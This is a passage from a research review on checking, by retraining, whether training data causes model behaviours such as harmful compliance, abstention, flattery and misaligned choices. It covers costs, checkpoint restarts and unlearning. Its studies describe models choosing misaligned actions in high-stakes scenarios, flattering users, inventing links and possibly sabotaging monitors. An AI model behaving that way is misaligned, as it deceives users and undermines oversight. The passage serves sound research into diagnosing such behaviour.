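Luo and colleagues found much weaker results when deleting examples from ordinary fine-tuning data. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 dataset and used EK-FAC to estimate which 1,600 most strengthened abstention and which 1,600 most weakened it. They used the same data order in every run and compared the results with interventions on several random sets of the same size.

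Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight in training, had no reliable advantage over doing the same to random ones. Abstention sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. If the ranking was right, larger changes should have produced larger effects, but the researchers found no consistent pattern when they varied the weight or selected 800 or 3,200 examples.

Their test of safety refusals gave a similar result. Deleting the examples ranked as strengthening refusal the most left OLMo 2 7B safer than deleting random examples did, the opposite of what the ranking predicted. This held on all five benchmarks of harmful requests, not just on the jailbreak prompts mentioned earlier.

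The ranking did much better when the researchers kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with refusals. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Strengthening" examples rewritten | "Weakening" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
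| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

In every model, rewriting influential examples increased abstention more than rewriting random ones did. It also made the models more likely to decline questions they should have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68–71%, compared with 73% after random rewriting.

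Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good training examples to intervene on even when deleting those examples has little effect. Many of the selected questions were close to unanswerable, so their answers could teach the model either to abstain or to answer. Deleting the original answers may have had little effect because the rest of the data taught similar behavior.

Deletion is still the more relevant test for diagnosing a behavior, because rewriting can introduce a new cause. A ranking that succeeds only when researchers rewrite the top-ranked examples is useful for choosing which data to edit, but it does not establish that those examples caused the behavior.

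The rankings also transferred surprisingly well between models when used for rewriting. OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. In the other three models, rewriting examples chosen with the 1B model's ranking still worked much better than rewriting random ones. A small model's ranking may therefore be good enough for choosing which data to edit, even if it is too inaccurate for a removal test.

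### The record so far

*DATE-LM* compares attribution methods more broadly, on tasks that include choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at every task, and in some tasks simpler tools such as classifiers matched or beat attribution. Results also depended on task design. When the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, attribution methods did substantially worse if the harmless data included safe answers to unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples.

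Much of this evidence concerns detection, and *DATE-LM* does not report what share of rankings survive retraining. It avoids relying on the LDS, which requires hundreds of retraining runs and is therefore impractical for larger models.

The next table collects the main outcomes.

| Source | Setting | Method | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B, all bad career advice | EK-FAC | Delete the top fifth or a random fifth | Passed, about 40% against 45% |
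| Paulo and colleagues | The same data | Influence scores | Train on each tenth of the ranking | Mostly ordered |
| *Concept Influence* | Qwen2.5-7B, four half-bad datasets | Concept influence | Delete the highest or lowest scores | Passed on all four |
| *Concept Influence* | Mathematics with wrong answers | Vector filter | Delete the highest or lowest scores | Sometimes failed |
| Luo and colleagues | Four models, abstention | EK-FAC | Delete or reweight selected or random examples | No reliable advantage |
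| Luo and colleagues | The same models | EK-FAC | Rewrite selected or random examples | Clear advantage, but not a test of the original cause |
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | EK-FAC, ten models | LDS with five seeds | 0.464 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2, single passages | LoRIF | Correlation with measured effects | 0.397 |
| Xiao and Aranguri | OLMo 2 7B, harmful compliance | Activations, gradients and a judge model | Delete top-ranked or random pairs | Passed in all nine comparisons |
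| Rosser and Lee | OLMo 3 7B, seven behaviors | EK-FAC, activations, a probe and a judge model | Delete top-ranked or random examples | Clear success only for refusal |

Counting the successes in this table would not give a meaningful survival rate. The tests use different standards, and several rows come from the same experiment. Researchers also choose which behaviors to study, often picking data they already know to be harmful, and rankings that work are probably more likely to be published.

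Estimating how often attribution rankings survive retraining would require a varied set of behaviors, chosen before anyone knew which ones deletion could remove, and enough seeds to detect small effects. Rosser and Lee's experiment comes closest in its choice of behaviors, and only one of its seven behaviors clearly passed the retraining test. But the experiment used one model and a short fine-tuning run, so the rate for full-scale training could be quite different.

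## What does a test cost, and what can replace a full retraining?

Testing one suspect in the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. If the suspect is in the pretraining data, the same test can cost over a hundred times as much, because every arm may have to be trained from scratch. Most of the money goes on training, so researchers try to train less by repeating only part of the original run, using a smaller model, or calculating what retraining would have done.

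### Adding up the cost

For a test with *A* arms and *n* models in each, the cost is

$$C = C_{\text{rank}} + A \, n \, (C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{eval}})$$

where the three prices on the right are for ranking the data, training one model and evaluating one model. The experimenter pays for the ranking once, but pays for training again with every arm and every seed.

Xiao and Aranguri give prices for three ways of ranking OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs. Comparing activations would take 12 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and cost about $30 at $2.50 an hour. They ran this method on a consumer graphics card instead, which took 36 hours and cost about $10. Gradient similarity took 128 hours on an H100 and cost $320, and the judge model cost $500.

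These prices make the activation method look a little cheaper than it is. To find the direction that represented the fault, the researchers first had a judge model rate 3.2 million responses, 100 for each of 8,000 requests in four set-ups. The $30 seems to exclude this step, since the paper calls the method cheaper "once trained". The gradient method used the 150 prompts that came out of the same step, while the toxicity ranking needed only a one-line instruction.

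Even so, ranking was a small part of the work. The published results cover 41 models, each of which needed a full DPO run: a baseline, 36 with individual pairs deleted or swapped, and four with whole source models deleted. Training every condition three times would have taken 123 runs.

Rosser and Lee report that retraining accounted for most of the time and cost of their OLMo 3 experiments, even with a heavily shortened run. Seven behaviors, four rankings and two deletion sizes make 56 possible arms before any repeats. They tracked the effect of deleting more and more data for only one behavior and one ranking, because each curve of these effects took over two hours to produce.

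The number of behaviors also affects which ranking method needs the least compute. A judge model has to read the whole dataset again for each new rubric, and it used the most compute of their methods. EK-FAC used the second most, about two hours on eight H200 chips. But most of that went to measuring the curvature of the training objective, which only has to be done once because it doesn't depend on the behavior.

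### A small budget

The cost of a training run depends mainly on model size and the number of training tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the compute needed to train one 6.9-billion-parameter base model on about 550 billion tokens at roughly 20,000 H100 hours, or $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. Their SFT stage used about 4 billion tokens. At the same speed, it would take around 145 H100 hours and cost about $360.

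Suppose a team suspects a block of SFT data in a model of this size. It trains three arms with four seeds each: one on the full data, one without the suspected block, and one with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed. It spends $500 ranking the data with a judge model and an assumed $20 per model on sampling and scoring responses.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | One pass over the data | $500 |
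| Training | 12 models × $360 | $4,320 |
| Evaluation | 12 models × $20 | $240 |
| Total | | $5,060 |

Using a $30 ranking would save only 9% of this. Training one model per arm would cut the total to $1,640 but leave the team unable to measure training noise. With four models per arm, the team can reliably detect a drop of about twice the standard deviation between models. Detecting a drop half as large takes 16 models per arm and costs $18,740.

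A second suspect of the same size can share the baseline and the random-removal control, so testing it would add only four models, or $1,520, plus the cost of any new ranking. Testing several suspects together is therefore cheaper than testing each separately.

The budget excludes salaries, failed runs and the work of getting the original training code to run. It also depends on the team having the checkpoint from before SFT. If the suspected cause were in pretraining and the team had to train from scratch, 12 models would cost $600,000.

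### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues did full pretraining runs to test an idea they call self-fulfilling misalignment, which is hard to check any other way. The internet contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text might come to expect AI assistants to behave that way, and then behave that way itself.

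The researchers compared four models. The first trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on the same text, filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI and documents that mentioned other intelligent non-humans negatively, such as the computer HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged documents, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of the remaining ones to keep the amount of training the same. The third and fourth models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose the misaligned action (third model) or the aligned one (fourth model).

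The evaluation had 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and for each one the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar scenarios. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so that they could test whether the effects would generalize. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

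| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI replaced | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the removal test. Misaligned choices fell by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which is decent evidence that text about AI contributed to them. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, not just stories about misaligned AI, so the test can't separate the effect of those stories from the effect of other text about AI. Also, none of the four arms replaced a random 9% of the documents.

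The third row is a kind of add-back test, with a much weaker result. The extra documents raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the questions they resembled and not at all on the others. This may be because ordinary text already describes plenty of misaligned AI, so a little more makes no difference. Adding the same documents to the filtered text would better test whether they are sufficient to cause misalignment.

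With two options, a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. A model that always picked the first option would too, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The rates of 45% and 51% may therefore partly reflect models with no strong preference. The drop to 31% is harder to explain by guessing.

The fourth row has the most striking result, but it doesn't test the suspected cause, because adding examples of good behavior can make a model behave well whatever made it misbehave before. Swapping labels did much the same in OLMo 2. Adding good examples is a promising fix and worked better than filtering in this experiment.

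Tice and colleagues trained only one model per arm because more seeds were too expensive. Their error bars show variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, not across training runs. For the baseline, they applied their own mid-training to the pretrained model from EleutherAI's filtering experiment instead of pretraining a new model. The 36-point effect of the aligned examples is probably too large to be training noise, but the 6-point effect of the misaligned examples could be.

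They then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with added aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with added misaligned examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

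### Adding the documents late

To save money, Tice and colleagues also tried inserting the synthetic documents only near the end of training. For some models, they added the documents during mid-training, about the last 9% of base training. They trained others for another billion tokens after base training, half of them synthetic and half repeated from mid-training. At the speed of their full run, a billion tokens takes about 36 hours and costs roughly $90.

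Adding the aligned examples only in the final billion tokens worked nearly as well as including them throughout training. After post-training, the model trained on them only at the end chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. A developer who wants to improve a model could therefore save a lot of compute by adding such examples late in training.

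Late insertion is a less reliable way to find out what earlier data did. Before post-training, documents added late had a larger effect than the same kind of document spread throughout training. After post-training, the misaligned examples left the model less misaligned than the baseline when they were spread throughout, but inserting them late could produce a lasting increase in misalignment. Someone who saw that increase and ran only the $90 test would conclude that such documents make the finished model worse, which was not true of the full run.

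### Restarting from a saved checkpoint

A more faithful way to save money is to repeat a short stretch of the original pretraining with edited documents. In the procedure described in *Rewriting History*, the experimenter picks test questions that the model learned to answer between two checkpoints, finds the documents in that stretch that might have taught it the answers, and edits or replaces them. The experimenter then restarts training from the earlier checkpoint, with the saved state of the optimizer (the program that updates the weights), the same learning rate, and all the other documents in their original order.

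The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They restarted training for 500 steps at a time on the smaller model and 150 on the larger one. They replaced each document they removed with another from the next stretch of data. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals, so the rest of the data barely shifted position.

The experiments on removing pairs of linked terms, described earlier, used this procedure. The researchers also reversed it by moving documents that mentioned both terms of a fact into an earlier stretch, and the model learned those facts sooner. In another experiment, they swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned professions the model linked with men or women. This minimal edit kept each document's topic and nearly all its words, and it reduced the bias in both models.

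For harder questions, they replaced the 1,000 documents that a keyword search found most relevant to each one. The table shows the models' accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs.

| Questions | Model | Original documents | Relevant documents replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, many subjects | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU, many subjects | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
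| OpenBookQA, science | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA, science | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ, science | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ, science | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

Accuracy fell less in all six cases when a different search method chose the same number of documents per question to replace, so the choice of documents mattered as well as the number. But accuracy never fell to the level of always giving the most common answer. The search may have missed relevant documents, and it also found many irrelevant ones. GPT-5 classified only 10–61% of the matched documents as containing enough information to give the correct answer, depending on the questions and the search method.

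The researchers chose these questions because the model had answered them correctly at the later checkpoint, so its accuracy there was 100%. When they repeated the same training on the same documents, accuracy was only 78–90%, as the column for the original documents shows. Comparing the edited runs with the original checkpoint, instead of with these repeat runs, would have made the effect look 10 to 22 points larger than it was. Even runs with identical starting weights and data gave different results, which the researchers attribute to the way training is split across many chips.

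Restarting assumes that the behavior and its causes both appear in the stretch of training being repeated. Documents from before the restart still influence the model, and those that come after the repeated stretch might teach the same thing, so a successful edit may only postpone the behavior. The method also works best for things a model can show early in pretraining, such as facts and word associations. A model 3,000 steps into pretraining can't act as an assistant, so the experimenter can't measure whether it flatters users or sabotages its monitors.

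### Deletion that only delays

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, directly observed this kind of postponement in deletion tests on four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They studied the formation of an induction head rather than a behavior. An induction head is a small component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next.

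The researchers used influence functions to estimate which training samples contributed most to the component during the stretch of training in which it formed. They then repeated that stretch without learning from up to 10% of the samples. They kept these samples in their batches but ignored their gradients, so the order of the data and the number of steps didn't change. In other runs, they inserted extra copies of the same samples.

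Ignoring the influential samples prevented the component from forming or delayed it, and extra copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had a negligible effect. The most influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as code, data tables, or strings of meaningless characters. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text rose and fell with the component.

But the models with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores. The component even began to form when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in that stretch. The influential samples sped up something that the rest of the data would have produced anyway. Someone who measured the models halfway through would have seen a large gap and might have called those samples the cause. Any test on a shortened run risks this mistake, so it helps to measure the behavior at several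 points and see whether the gap is closing.

### From small models to large ones

A test on a small model can replace one on a large model only if data affects both in the same way. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They took 2,000 training samples that were influential for the 14-million-parameter model, had a language model describe the patterns in them, and generated new data with those patterns. They then added this data to the training data of all four models and measured the strength of the induction heads.

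| Model | Score with added data | Score without added data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.485 | 0.432 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 0.523 | 0.472 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 0.352 | 0.304 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 0.558 | 0.508 | 9.8% |

The patterns helped the 160M model, which is 11 times larger than the model they came from. Oddly, patterns taken from the 160M model itself raised its score by only 2.6%. Chen and colleagues see the result as strong evidence that the same patterns matter at every model size. It could also mean that the outcome depends a good deal on which patterns the language model happened to describe. The team also applied its ranking to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the top samples and did not retrain.

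Induction heads are also a favorable case because nearly every language model develops them. Misbehavior varies more with model size. The fault in OLMo 2 appeared in 25% of responses from the 32B model but only about 7% from the 7B model, so a test on the smaller model could identify the right data but underestimate the problem. Emergent misalignment showed the opposite pattern in Golechha and colleagues' work, where Olmo 32B generalized only weakly from insecure code. Filtering pretraining data for a specialized subject became more effective as training scaled up.

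Small models may also be unable to show the behavior at all. One that never sabotages anything may just lack the skill. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions partly because their models couldn't carry out long tasks with tools. Small-model tests are therefore better for narrowing down suspected causes than for estimating how much a cause matters in the model that people will use.

### Repeating only the last stage

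Xiao and Aranguri restarted from the SFT checkpoint and repeated only DPO. This is equivalent to a full retraining when the suspected cause is in the repeated stage and no later stage follows, because the new model gets the same training as the old one except for the suspected cause.

Retraining gives only an approximate answer if the experimenter stops early. For example, if the suspected cause is in the SFT data and the developer repeats SFT but skips the DPO and reinforcement learning that normally follow, the result applies to a model that nobody would release. Later training can reverse the order of the arms, as it did for Tice and colleagues' model with added misaligned examples. When a full repeat of the later stages is too expensive, the experimenter can at least put one pair of models through them to check that the difference remains.

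Repeating a late stage can also mislead when the behavior began earlier, as most of the OLMo 3 habits seem to have. Evaluating the checkpoint from before that stage first is a quick way to catch this.

### A data sample and LoRA

Rosser and Lee also saved money by training on 1% of the data and using LoRA. Before sampling, they dropped every example longer than 8,192 tokens. This keeps training affordable, but a habit that OLMo 3 learned mainly from its longest reasoning examples would be weaker or absent after this smaller training run.

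Whether a short run is a good stand-in for the full one depends on what the experimenter measures. OLMo 3 is supposed to mark where its reasoning ends and its answer begins. The mid-trained model did so in 53.5% of responses, the model from the short run in 97.9% and the released model in 99.6%. But only about half of the short-run model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with nearly all of the released model's. A proxy run should therefore match the full one on the behavior under test, not just on format.

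An imperfect deletion also leaves fewer of the targeted examples in a small sample than in the full dataset. Rosser and Lee's sample had about 50 examples with wording about valid feelings, and the same share of the full dataset would be about 5,000. A filter that catches 95% of them would leave two or three in the sample but 250 in the full dataset. In some experiments on emergent misalignment, a few hundred bad examples were enough to cause broad misbehavior, although they weren't diluted by millions of others. If the number of bad examples matters more than their share, a deletion that works in the sample could fail in full training. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question for pretraining.

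An experimenter who uses LoRA also assumes that training small added matrices generalizes in the same way as updating all the weights. This assumption failed for subliminal learning, where the effect disappeared when researchers updated every weight. The experimenter can test it by fully fine-tuning two models, one with the suspected cause and one without it.

### Calculating the result of retraining

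Influence functions can predict the outcome of a deletion without training anything. Chen and colleagues go through the derivation. Give one training example *z* a little extra weight *ε*, and ask how the best weights *θ* for the model change. The answer is

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where *L(z)* is the model's error on the example and *H* is the curvature of the training objective. In a dataset of *N* examples, each normally has a weight of 1/*N*, so deleting one means setting *ε* to −1/*N*. For any measure *f* of the model's behavior, the predicted effect of deleting a set *S* is then

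$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This is a straight-line forecast, which assumes that the slope at the current model stays the same however much data is deleted. The forecast for a group is the sum of the forecasts for its members, so it can't represent redundancy. In the earlier example of the flattering model, removing the transcripts lowered the rate by 2 points, removing the role-play lowered it by 1, and removing both lowered it by 37. Even if the forecasts for the single removals were exactly right, the forecast for removing both would be 3 points.

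The forecast also depends on the assumption that training has reached a single best solution. Methods such as the one by Bae and colleagues avoid part of this problem by approximately following the steps of training. They are more realistic, but they need more computation, and their forecasts are still based on a single training run.

For GPT-2, forecasts from EK-FAC correlated moderately (about 0.46) with the measured effects of removing half the data and retraining. That is good enough to choose which deletions to test but not to replace the test, particularly when the outcome is a rate of misbehavior, which can stay flat and then drop suddenly instead of changing smoothly as error does.

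### Predicting the effect of a dataset

A newer approach tries to predict what a model will learn from a whole dataset. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes passing preference pairs through a model before training on them, and measuring which concepts inside the model separate the accepted responses from the rejected ones. The method uses those concepts to forecast what DPO will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire reports an R² of 0.9, meaning that its forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes measured after training.

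The company worked mostly with Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the Olmo models, and trained models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It found that DPO made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, and traced this partly to pairs in which a fictional setting excused an unsafe answer. A model trained on the corrected data refused such requests. Training on another group of pairs led models to write vivid stories about fish dying from the smell of flatulence, a behavior few people would have thought to test for.

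Goodfire also planted a known cause by adding goblins to some of the responses. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, even in unrelated contexts. The method found the planted data, and its interventions removed the effect.

Two natural faults were harder to remove. After DPO, models invented web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire found the data that seemed responsible for each fault, but its interventions only partly reduced them. Even if a forecast of what a dataset will teach is accurate, removing the flagged examples may not prevent the behavior, because the remaining pairs may also teach it.

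The R² describes a forecast for the full dataset, not for the effect of a deletion. Large changes in common traits, such as answer length, could account for much of it even if forecasts for rare behaviors were poor. Some of the interventions changed the training process as well as the data, so a successful fix doesn't always test the diagnosis. Goodfire also sells a product based on the method. Still, a forecast before training could save a lot of money if it narrows a long list of suspects to one or two worth retraining for.

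### Unlearning

Unlearning is an appealing substitute for retraining because it starts from the finished model, so the experimenter doesn't need the original checkpoints. In a common version, the experimenter trains the model a little further to make the suspect data less likely, while training on other data to preserve the model's general abilities. This takes only as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. If the misbehavior disappears, the suspect data appears to have caused it.

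Unlearning can stand in for retraining only if the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the data. This is doubtful, because pushing a model away from examples of harmful compliance teaches it not to comply, which would lower the behavior rate even if those examples had no part in causing the fault. In this respect unlearning is closer to swapping labels, or to training against the behavior, than to deleting data. As a control, Riedl compared unlearning highly ranked documents with unlearning random ones from the same topic, which shows whether the choice of documents matters. For misbehavior, a stricter control would be to unlearn examples that look just as bad but were never in the training data. If that lowers the rate equally, the drop from unlearning the suspected examples is no evidence that they caused the misbehavior.

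Unlearning can also fail in the other direction. The suspect may have changed how the model learned from everything that came after it, and a short unlearning run at the end may not undo those effects. Unlearning may also just hide the behavior, as *Position* warns. Briefly retraining the unlearned model on harmless data and measuring the behavior again would catch some of these cases.

Gradient routing is a better option when researchers know the suspected cause before training. They can compare the model with and without that cause after a single run by deleting the separate weights that gradient routing assigns to it. But most suspicions about a model's behavior arise after training, when it is too late to set this up.
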